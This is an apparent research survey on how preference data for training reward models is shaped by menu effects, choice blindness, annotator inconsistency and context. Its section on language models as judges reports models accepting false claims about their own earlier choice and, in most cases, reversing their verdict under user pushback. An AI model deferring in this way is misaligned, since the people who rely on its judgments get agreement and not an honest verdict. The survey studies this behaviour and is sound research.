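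If this carries over to text, comparing responses two at a time doesn't prevent menu effects. An annotator who has just read the list of every side effect might still have it in mind when comparing the short painkiller answer with the warning, and the record of that comparison wouldn't include the list. But Simonson also described his options with pairs of numbers. The compromise effect may depend on such numbers, as the attraction effect does, because it is much harder to see that one answer lies halfway between two others when all three are paragraphs.

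Simonson also told some students that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification, which strengthened the attraction effect. Among these students, 65 percent chose a car with a smoother ride and lower gas mileage when the decoy favored it, and 17 percent chose it when the decoy favored the other car. Among students whose answers were confidential, the figures were 59 and 29 percent. The compromise effect hardly changed. Developers sometimes ask annotators to explain their choices, hoping for more careful judgments. This result suggests that the request can also change which option people choose.

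### Choosing, pricing and rating

How people are asked to report a preference can matter as much as the options they are offered. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male undergraduates choose between pairs of bets and later price each bet separately. One bet in each pair had a higher chance of winning, and the other had a larger prize. For example, one might offer a 90 percent chance of $10 and the other a 20 percent chance of $50. Students who chose the bet with the higher chance of winning often put a higher price on the other one.

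Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward, usually by too little. A large prize therefore raises a bet's price more than its appeal in a direct choice. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they later reported the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average, so the effect wasn't limited to students.

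Asking annotators to rate responses from 1 to 10 might likewise produce a different order from asking them to choose. The mechanism may not transfer, though. The prize is a natural starting point for setting a price because both are in dollars, but a painkiller answer contains no number that an annotator could use in the same way.

A second kind of reversal seems closer to annotation. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) describes an example that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed. One dictionary has 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other has 10,000 entries and looks new. People who see only one of them tend to value the intact dictionary more, but people who see both tend to prefer the one with more entries. A torn cover looks bad on its own, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without a comparison.

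In *The evaluability hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) reported four experiments with college students. Preferences could change between joint and separate evaluation when one attribute was easy to judge alone and the other was hard. In later experiments, Hsee (1998) found that people judging one set of dinnerware at a time favored a set of 24 intact pieces over a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The order reversed when people saw both sets. The separate judgments look like a mistake here, since the owner of the larger set could throw the broken pieces away. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies and argued that such reversals generally occur because some attributes are harder to judge alone than others.

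An annotator who reads only the short painkiller answer may not notice that it omits the warning, but the omission is obvious next to the answer that includes it. Side-by-side comparison would then give more weight to completeness, while single ratings would give more weight to qualities that are easy to judge alone, such as tone. Neither format is always better, because comparison can draw attention to something important but can also exaggerate a small difference that a user who reads only one answer would never notice. Hsee's goods had attributes that people could count, so the size of the effect for text is unknown without an experiment on text.

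### Preferences constructed during the task

Many psychologists conclude from results like these that people often construct preferences while answering a question rather than recalling them. For example, someone pricing a bet starts from the prize, and someone judging a dictionary on its own looks at its cover. Simonson proposes that people who are unsure which option is better pick the one supported by the best reasons. A decoy gives them a reason to choose the target, as a middle position does for the compromise.

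A constructed preference can still be predictable. Simonson, for example, predicted the compromise effect before he tested for it. People can also have firm preferences about some things and construct others, so the idea that preferences are constructed doesn't imply that every answer is arbitrary.

Constructed preferences pose a different problem for reward models than random error does. If annotators sometimes press the wrong button, collecting votes from more people will reveal the true share. But if the side-by-side display leads most annotators to notice the same omission, more votes will only give a more precise estimate of what people prefer under that display. The display is part of the hidden context, and because it is the same for every record, the data cannot be used to estimate its effect. Wu (2026) similarly argues in *Aligning to Illusions* against treating all instability in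 preferences as noise, citing *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* for the finding that simple changes in wording or display shift annotators' preferences.

People may also be unaware of what influenced them. Wu describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position, and they justified their choices with differences that didn't exist.

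### Secretly swapped choices

In 2005, psychologists asked people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps as they happened, and many then explained a choice they hadn't made. Wu tested this effect, known as choice blindness, on the kind of comparison used to train reward models.

He recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each saw 20 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, with two responses side by side, and picked the better response. On half of these trials, the next page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four times per participant, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of these 200 swaps, so 91 percent went unnoticed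 or at least unreported.

Wu's 95 percent confidence interval of 86 to 94 percent is probably too narrow, because it treats the 200 trials as independent although each person supplied four of them. All 18 objections came from 11 people, and the other 39 never objected.

In one case, a participant compared two responses to a prompt about why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and chose the one that mentioned Venus. The page then displayed the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

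Wu used language models to classify the justifications, without telling them which ones he had already counted as objections:

| What the participant wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had actually chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the response they had rejected | 21% |
| Praise too vague to fit either one | 35.5% |

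These results don't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants could no longer see the two responses together, and the heading identified one of them as their choice. Someone with good reasons for the first choice could still trust the heading, or notice the mismatch and not bother to object. Nine participants who had never objected described the manipulation when asked about it in a questionnaire afterward. In about a third of the swaps, the written reasons still matched the original choice, so some trace of that judgment remained.

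The 91 percent figure is not an error rate for preference data, because the swap took place after the participant had chosen, and in ordinary annotation the developer records that first choice. To find out whether the choice was stable, a researcher would have to show the same pair again and ask for a new decision, which Wu leaves to future work. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This low agreement is a more direct sign that many of the choices were close or contested, but it could come from people who waver or from people who disagree with one another.

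The experiment undermines using explanations to check labels. If annotators will defend a choice they never made, a sensible justification is weak evidence that the recorded label is the one they intended. Asking annotators to confirm their past choices would probably miss most recording errors, at least if the page showed only one response. It could even do harm. Wu cites earlier studies in which swapping people's choices of faces affected their later choices, and reversing their recorded political attitudes shifted their voting intentions.

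### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of annotators. Wu ran a version of the experiment on fifteen models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model on choosing the other response and asked what made that one stronger.

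Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 percent of the time. The test is easier for a model than for a person, because the earlier answer is still in the text the model is processing. When Wu had the models state their choice without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false attribution significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still corrected it almost every time.

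Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message correctly described the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model gave way 91 percent of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the condition for two others. A model that gave way may have had no firm judgment, or it may have treated the user's opinion as evidence or simply deferred. A developer can therefore learn little from a judge's verdict if the request for it reveals which answer someone wants. The best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than the ones Wu tested, and their rates may differ.

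### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Wu's third experiment measured how much wrong labels harm reward models. He took 160,800 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of them, and trained two reward models on the result, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion).

The Bradley–Terry model predicts most of what happened. If a fraction p of annotators prefer y and a developer swaps a random fraction s of the labels, the share of records that favor y becomes

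s + (1 − 2s) × p.

If a fraction s of the labels is swapped at random, and s is below one half, the share of labels favoring a response is above 50 percent exactly when the original share p is. Swapping therefore preserves the order of the responses but shrinks the gaps between their scores. When p is 73 percent, the true gap is 1. Swapping 10 percent of the labels lowers the share to 68 percent and the gap to 0.78, and swapping 30 percent lowers them to 59 percent and 0.37.

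Accordingly, accuracy on a test set fell only slightly. For DeBERTa, it dropped by 0.9 points with 10 percent of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30 percent. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. Wu estimates that the gap halved with 16 percent of labels wrong for DeBERTa and 33 percent for Gemma. The formula implies that for a flexible model with unlimited data, the gap would halve with at most 25 percent of labels wrong, so Gemma's higher figure must be due to how it learned from limited data.

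Smaller gaps weaken the later training of the language model even when accuracy does not fall, so a developer who checks only accuracy would not notice. With τ at 0.5, a gap of 0.37 multiplies the odds of the better response by only about 2.1, compared with 7.4 for the original gap of 1.

Wu also swapped 30 percent of the labels selectively. Swapping the pairs with the largest score gaps left the average gap mostly intact, while swapping those with the smallest gaps nearly eliminated it. He argues that swaps on small-gap pairs are the more realistic danger, since people are most likely to accept a swap when their preference is weak. His evidence for that link comes from the language-model judges, not the 50 participants. Reversing every label on these pairs is also harsher than what unsure annotators would do, because they would get about half of them right. If the votes on these pairs had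 been close to even, reversing them all would have left them close to even, so the damage suggests that many of the pairs still contained real information about what people prefer.

Finally, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. He judged the picks with the reward model trained on the unaltered labels. The model trained with half of the labels swapped necessarily did no better than random picking, because such labels contain no information. But the scores it gave its own picks still rose as it chose from more responses. It also tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between score and length.

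### Beliefs about an agent's abilities

In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues varied what people expected an AI agent to do. In their model, annotators judge each action by its advantage, which is the total reward they expect if the agent takes the action and then behaves as they believe it will, minus the total they expect if it behaves that way from the start. If we ignore discounting and the size of the noise, choices between excerpts of the agent's behavior then follow the Bradley–Terry formula, where an excerpt's score is the total advantage of its actions.

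Suppose overtaking a slow car is worth 10 if the agent completes the maneuver and −40 if it crashes, and staying behind is worth 0. An annotator who thinks the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time values overtaking at 7.5 and chooses it. An annotator who assigns the same values to the outcomes but thinks the agent succeeds 70 percent of the time values overtaking at −5 and chooses staying behind.

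To test whether beliefs have this effect, the researchers recruited 259 people. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, another saw the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

After attention checks and some random removals to equalize the groups, 46 people remained in each. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which means that, if we ignore ties, a random member of the crash group gave more cautious answers than a random member of the good-driving group about 65 percent of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

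The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. This could bias the comparison, because the videos may also have affected which answers people felt confident about. Seeing the crash might also have made people more cautious about driving in general, regardless of what they thought of this car. The researchers partly addressed this by asking which skills the car needed to learn, and the crash group's answers were more critical of its safety. The video therefore probably changed beliefs about the car, but the experiment can't rule out other effects on preferences.

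Correcting annotators' beliefs doesn't always produce a better agent. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid beside a cliff, with some of its moves replaced by random ones. When 30 or 50 percent of its moves were random, the agent did best if the simulated annotators knew the correct rate. When 10 percent were random, it earned an average of 3.1 if the annotators assumed none were, and 1.5 if they knew the correct rate.

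The researchers recommend showing annotators representative examples of what an agent can currently do. A misleading selection would change their choices just as effectively, so a developer would need to record which examples each annotator saw. Their human study used driving videos, whereas a chatbot usually has less opportunity to make mistakes after giving its answer. The closest parallel in text is advice that a user must carry out, such as repair instructions, where an annotator's choice may depend on how competent they imagine the user is.

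## Patterns in collected votes and ratings

Experiments can show that a decoy or a video changes what people choose, but not how often such influences matter in the data developers collect. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of them in large public datasets. Nobody experimentally varied the conditions under which people chose in these datasets, so a pattern can have several possible causes.

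### Votes between closely related chatbots

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Each model gets a single Bradley–Terry score, which determines its place in a public ranking. Under these scores, odds multiply across pairs, so if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 6 to 1. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, call this the product rule and test it on 1.8 million votes.

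They expected the rule to fail for close relatives, such as two versions of one model. Like the two red buses in the earlier example, near-copies share most of the qualities that people disagree about, so a vote between them comes down to a few details. The better one should then win more often than the scores imply. To measure this, the researchers added a multiplier k to the formula:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (score of i − score of j).

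The ordinary Bradley–Terry model sets k to 1 for every pair. If k is 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70 percent becomes 76 percent.

| Relation between the two models | Pairs, 2023–2024 | k, 2023–2024 votes | 95% interval | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

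For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B. The two models' results against shared opponents imply a win rate of only 60.3 percent.

The 2025 dataset covers newer models but has only a thirteenth as many votes. Its three multipliers together differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004). With the main analysis's minimum number of votes per pair, each individual multiplier has an interval that includes 1 or comes very close to it. The newer data are therefore consistent with the older result but would be weak evidence alone.

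The estimates also depend on how one treats ties. Voters called a tie in 44 percent of votes between versions and 35 percent of votes between unrelated models, and the main analysis excludes them. When Bakshi and colleagues modeled ties as a third outcome, the multipliers for versions, sizes and same-lab models were 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides gave 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Comparisons between related models were more decisive than those between unrelated models in every case, but the 1.37 multiplier for versions applies only to votes in which people picked a winner.

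### How grouping pairs makes the multiplier identifiable

If every pair had its own multiplier, the votes couldn't be used to test the product rule, because they don't distinguish a pair's multiplier from its score gap, just as they don't distinguish a prompt's noise level from its score gaps. For example, a gap of 0.42 with a multiplier of 1.45 fits the Llama result about as well as a gap of 0.3 with a multiplier of 2.

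Bakshi and colleagues addressed this with information from outside the votes. Before looking at any votes, they used public names and documentation to label each pair of models as versions, sizes, same-lab or unrelated. They gave all pairs in a group the same multiplier, k, and fixed it at 1 for unrelated pairs, so the statistical model needs only three multipliers beyond the usual scores. Two related models' results against unrelated models determine the gap between their scores, and the votes between the two show how much more decisive their direct comparisons are than that gap implies.

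The multiplier measures decisiveness relative to unrelated pairs, assuming that those pairs all have the same multiplier. One test of this assumption is to look at unrelated pairs that share some other feature, such as launch date. New models get many votes just after launch, which might have distorted the comparisons between relatives. But unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launch timing doesn't seem to explain the effect.

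Correcting the scores hardly changes the ranking, because about 89 percent of votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In a simulation based on the fitted model, 3,000 direct votes between the two versions estimated the win rate with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points. When the new version received 3,000 votes against other models, the error was 2.7 points. Almost all of that error was bias, which more votes of the same kind would not remove.

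People may respond to fairly superficial details. In the 2025 data, votes were more decisive when the two answers used more similar wording, and the family labels added little to the prediction once the researchers accounted for wording. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor. In a 2024 sample, formatting predicted decisiveness best and the family labels still mattered, so similarity between answers may not fully explain why some votes are more decisive.

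### Adding a third answer

Arena always shows two answers, so votes there can be used to test the product rule but not Luce's axiom, which says that the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added or removed. To test the axiom, Bakshi and colleagues had eight language models answer 200 prompts from Arena and four other models pick the best of two or three anonymous answers.

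Each test compared two menus of three answers. Both menus included an answer from a model S and one from an outsider T. The third answer came from a close relative of S on one menu, and from an unrelated model about as strong as that relative on the other. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing T over S are the same on both menus. If the relative takes votes mainly from S, as the second red bus takes passengers from the first, those odds should be higher on the menu with the relative.

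The log-odds rose for all four judges, by an average of 0.10 (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.16). An increase of 0.10 would turn an even split between T and S into about 52.5 to 47.5.

These figures pool the choices from all 200 prompts. When the researchers compared the odds within each prompt, the average increase fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, each still showed a clear increase of 0.12.

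Pooling votes across prompts can create an apparent menu effect even if a judge obeys Luce's axiom on every prompt. Suppose the judge chooses each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. On half of the prompts, S and its relative each have a weight of 3 and T has a weight of 1. On the other half, S and its relative each have a weight of 1 and T has a weight of 3. The unrelated model has a weight of 2 on every prompt. When the unrelated model supplies the third answer, S and T each get a third of the votes overall. When the relative supplies it, S gets 31 percent and T gets 37 percent. The odds between S and T on each prompt are the same in both cases, but S falls behind overall because the relative is strongest on the prompts where S would have won most of its votes.

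The judges' votes support this explanation. Two versions of the same model tended to do well on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.35 between their win rates, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. Pooling therefore probably explains part of the effect, but it seems not to explain all of it, because the two judges still showed clear increases within prompts.

Evidence from people is more limited. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models and rate the responses on a slider. In the first turn of a conversation, each person saw responses from up to four models at once. Bakshi and colleagues found a clear red-bus shift in these data for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1.

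### Whether reward models have the same problem

An Arena score describes a model's performance across all prompts, so it can fail because the model is better at some prompts than others. A reward model scores each response to each prompt separately, and Bakshi and colleagues caution that their Arena result may not apply to reward models.

They suggest that it might carry over in part, because preference data often include two responses from the same language model to the same prompt. If votes between such similar responses are unusually decisive, a reward model will exaggerate their difference in quality relative to differences between less similar responses. Training the language model with that reward model would then push it too hard toward the better response.

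Bakshi and colleagues looked for this in 177,467 human comparisons of text summaries. The multiplier for two summaries by the same model was 1.17, relative to comparisons between a human's summary and a model's. But when they analyzed the two parts of the dataset separately, the multipliers were 1.02 and 1.08, neither clearly different from 1. Votes between more similar summaries were also less decisive, the opposite of the Arena pattern. The researchers call the test inconclusive.

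### Ratings that change

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types of answer, which they illustrate with people in PRISM who rated the same response differently:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but answers anyway. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude such answers or give them less weight.
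- A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot. One person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Here the researchers recommend asking a better question and interpreting the answers with caution.
- A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention. One person gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
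- A genuine preference reflects the person's actual values or tastes, even if these are not fully settled. One person gave 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with a political statement. The researchers would use such answers for training.

A search of PRISM found 136 pairs in which the same person scored responses to nearly identical prompts at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of these pairs had identical responses, and only 44 of those 65 came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, the responses differed, so the person may have had a good reason to change the score.

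The researchers sorted the 44 exact repeats by hand into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine preference. They chose these repeats because their scores differed, so the breakdown doesn't show how often people contradict themselves. It also depends heavily on the coders' judgment. For example, they counted all 18 contradictions about generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, largely because they couldn't think of a preference someone might have about a greeting.

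Some of the repeats may not come from separate occasions. In turns after the first of a PRISM conversation, people rated two responses from the same model side by side, and short replies can easily be identical. When the occasions were separate, the same reply may have appeared next to better or worse alternatives, so a changed score could be a menu effect.

The second dataset is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they thought differed only in wording. In 16.7 percent of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But the average ratings of those two requests differed by 15 points, which suggests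 that many people saw a real difference between them.

### What the consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 percent of the PluriHarms prompts. This sounds as if the filter removes people who changed their minds, but nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. The researchers instead grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed for each person and theme

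inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the person's ratings.

A high ratio means someone gave very different ratings to different prompts on one theme. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from how to remove your own address from a website to how to find a stranger's. One annotator rates them 80, 85, 90, 85 and 80, and another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 900, the first annotator's ratio is 0.02 and the second's is 1.1. The filter would keep the first annotator and might remove the second, who has sensibly distinguished harmless requests from harmful ones. Li and colleagues chose prompts with a wide range of harm levels, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary.

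People with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings overall (correlation −0.65), and the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves differed by 13 points. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. The same pattern would appear with stable judgments if some people judged a prompt mainly by its topic and others by exactly what it asks for. The first group would rate everything on an alarming topic as harmful, while the second would give low ratings to the harmless requests.

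The 18.6 percent figure is doubtful. To get it, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority's verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 percent. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, so the 18.6 percent figure seems to combine the effects of two opposite filters. Removing half of the annotators at random might also change some verdicts, and comparing the results with that baseline would show how much of the effect is due to consistency.

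The ratio also varies more between themes than between annotators. In the researchers' statistical model, annotators' demographic and psychological traits predict very little. Differences between themes make up about half of the remaining variance, and differences between annotators about 11 percent. Discarding all of an annotator's ratings is therefore a crude remedy, even if some of the ratings are noise.

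Asking people to rate the same prompts again would help separate noise from considered distinctions. A careless annotator's ratings would change unpredictably, while someone who judges each request on its details would rate it similarly the second time. Without that test, the filter may be removing considered distinctions as well as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve reward models.

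### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses directly. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response separately, and the researchers derived preferences from the scores. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference.

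The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and assigned causes. A disagreement could have more than one. The most common causes outside the category of refusals were these:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing and similar tasks | 14% | 22% |
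| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from annotators' individual inclinations, not mistakes. But some of these inclinations may be beliefs. For example, one prompt says, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database software). One response describes the software's strengths, and the other imitates its command line. Annotators who disagree about these responses may want the same thing for the user but differ about what the user meant, much as Ana and Ben differ about which medicines the user takes.

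The causes are also the researchers' interpretations, and the coders agreed only moderately. Each annotator judged a given pair only once, so we can't tell whether someone who preferred the shorter response would do so again. Saravanan and colleagues' rule for measuring persistent disagreement requires comparing judgments between people and within each person. MultiPref allows only comparisons between people, and PRISM doesn't allow even those, because no two people rated the same item, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out. The paper adds that few preference datasets with several annotators per item keep each person's labels.

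One newer dataset, from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), does include repeated choices. People compared chatbot responses written with and without access to their personal information, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68 percent). The rate was 74 percent when they had first called a response much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. If we ignore ties, someone who independently picks their favorite 80 percent of the time on every pair would also repeat their choice 68 percent of the time.

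These rates are rough because they come from only ten people. The dataset also can't show how much of the disagreement between people is persistent, because everyone judged responses to their own questions. But it suggests that strong preferences last longer than weak ones. The researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

Annotators can be much more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, then rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Judging similarity may be easier than deciding which response is better.

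### Four explanations for the same votes

Suppose chatbots A and B split their votes evenly. A new version of A beats B with 65 percent of the vote and beats A with 73 percent. The product rule predicts that the new version would beat A with only 65 percent, so this is the kind of pattern Bakshi and colleagues found. Each of the following explanations fits all three results:

| Source | What could be happening | Data that would help |
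|---|---|---|
| Type | Half of voters value the style shared by both versions of A at 1.5 more than B's, and half at 1.5 less | Several votes from each person |
| Occasion | Every voter switches between these two tastes from day to day | The same person's votes on different days |
| Prompt mix | Both versions of A are better than B by 1.5 on half of prompts and worse by 1.5 on the rest | Many votes on each prompt |
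| Menu | Voters all have the same values, but their votes between similar chatbots are 1.6 times as decisive | Repeated votes by one person on one prompt, close together |

In the first three cases, the new version is better than the old version, A, by 1 for every voter, day and prompt, so it gets 73 percent of the vote against A. Against B, it is ahead by 2.5 for half of the voters, days or prompts and behind by 0.5 for the other half, so its share of the vote averages 65 percent. Every individual vote follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and the product rule fails only because the totals mix different voters, days or prompts. In the menu case, the new version is ahead of both A and B by 0.62, and the multiplier raises its share against A to 73 percent.

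Bakshi and colleagues partly tested one of these explanations. They sorted the 2025 prompts into 20 topics and gave each model a separate score for each topic. The multipliers rose slightly instead of disappearing, so differences between broad topics don't explain the effect. Differences between prompts within a topic might still explain it, but Arena collects only one vote per prompt, which is too few to rule this out.

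## Tests of trained reward models

Recording more about annotators and their circumstances helps only if the trained reward model uses that information. A developer could state in every prompt which medicines the user takes, and the model might still give the painkiller warning the same score whichever medicines are listed. Researchers check for this by changing the input to a trained model and measuring how its scores change.

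A reward model's scores should change when relevant context changes and stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes. Some uses also need scores that are comparable across prompts. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a model that ignored prompts would be unaffected by any rewording of them, and a model that ranked the answers to every prompt perfectly could still shift all the scores for each prompt by an arbitrary amount.

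### Context that reverses the right answer

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset in which each item has one prompt, two responses and two contexts, and switching the context reverses which response is better. In one item, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The context either states a criterion or describes a situation, such as a student writing for a nutrition class. GPT-4 Turbo generated the items, and people agreed with its labels at least 95 percent of the time in a small check.

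A model that ignored the context would choose the same response both times and get exactly half of the answers right. The models tested did much better than that:

| Model | Accuracy with a stated criterion | Accuracy with a described situation |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
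| Mistral RM after training on similar items | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The extra training also helped on a separate dataset of conflicting instructions, where it raised Mistral RM's accuracy from 68 to 79 percent.

Models responded much less to context that conflicted with how they usually rate answers. Pitis and colleagues took comparisons from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to rate poor responses higher, which should have lowered agreement with the original human votes. UltraRM's agreement fell only from 77 to 72 percent, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell to 39 percent. Reward models would hardly ever be trained to favor bad answers, but the result shows that a model can do well with ordinary context and still fail to follow an explicit instruction.

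The researchers propose handling context in two steps: work out what it is, then judge the responses given that context. They prove that the error in a predicted gap between two responses is at most

Σ p(z) × |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| × |p(z) − p̂(z)|,

where z is a possible context, p(z) is its probability given the prompt, Δ(z) is the true gap in that context, and a hat marks the model's estimate. The left-hand sum measures errors in judging the responses, and the right-hand sum measures errors in guessing the context.

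These errors can cancel. Suppose Ana's beliefs and values about the painkiller answers are correct, but the model has learned Ben's. Each sum is then 1.52, yet the model predicts the correct gap of 0.1. Its mistake would show only if the context changed the odds.

In more recent benchmarks, too, models respond only partly to context. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had language models choose between responses, first without any criterion and then with one. Accuracy was 26 percent lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 percent lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the right answer under the criterion differed from the model's first choice. Difficulty may explain some of this drop, since the cases a model gets wrong without the criterion probably include more of the hard ones.

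*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains four responses to each of 1,097 requests, and four versions of each request, each written to make a different response the best answer. For a question about armed robbery, one version asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Among 24 reward models, the highest accuracy was 70 percent when comparing two responses and 49 percent when picking the best of four. A model that ignored the differences between versions of a request would score 50 and 25 percent. Language models wrote the requests and did most of the quality control, though Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the items by hand.

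A model can score above 50 percent without responding to context. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a response that meets a particular user's criteria with one designed to avoid them. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly up to 76 percent of the time without seeing anything about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and general quality. Their human ratings support this explanation, with average helpfulness of about 4.9 out of 5 for the chosen responses and between 4.3 and 4.6 for the rejected ones. RMGAP avoids this problem because each response is the right answer once.

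### Reversing a user's past choices

Users seldom state their criteria, so developers may instead put a few of a user's past comparisons in the reward model's input. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models trained this way learn from which response the user chose. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the past comparisons, without changing any of the text, and checked whether the model's prediction for a new pair reversed.

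The users were simulated, so the right answer after a swap was known. Some, for instance, always preferred the more honest response and others the more helpful one. The researchers used a swap only if every simulated user consistent with the new labels would prefer the opposite response in the new pair. The new labels were therefore enough to determine the answer, and a model that didn't change its prediction had failed to use them.

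Of the predictions that were correct before the swap, only 14 percent reversed. The reward models were built on two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama3.2-1B, and each received four past comparisons per prediction.

The models did make some use of the examples. On the dataset with two types of user, the Qwen model predicted 97 percent of its training comparisons correctly with the examples and 48 percent without them. On new comparisons, its accuracy was only 53 percent. It seems to have used the text of the examples to memorize its training data without learning what each user liked. Instructing the model to pay attention to the labels raised the reversal rate from 7 to 9 percent on this dataset but lowered it from 21 to 8 percent on one with four types of user.

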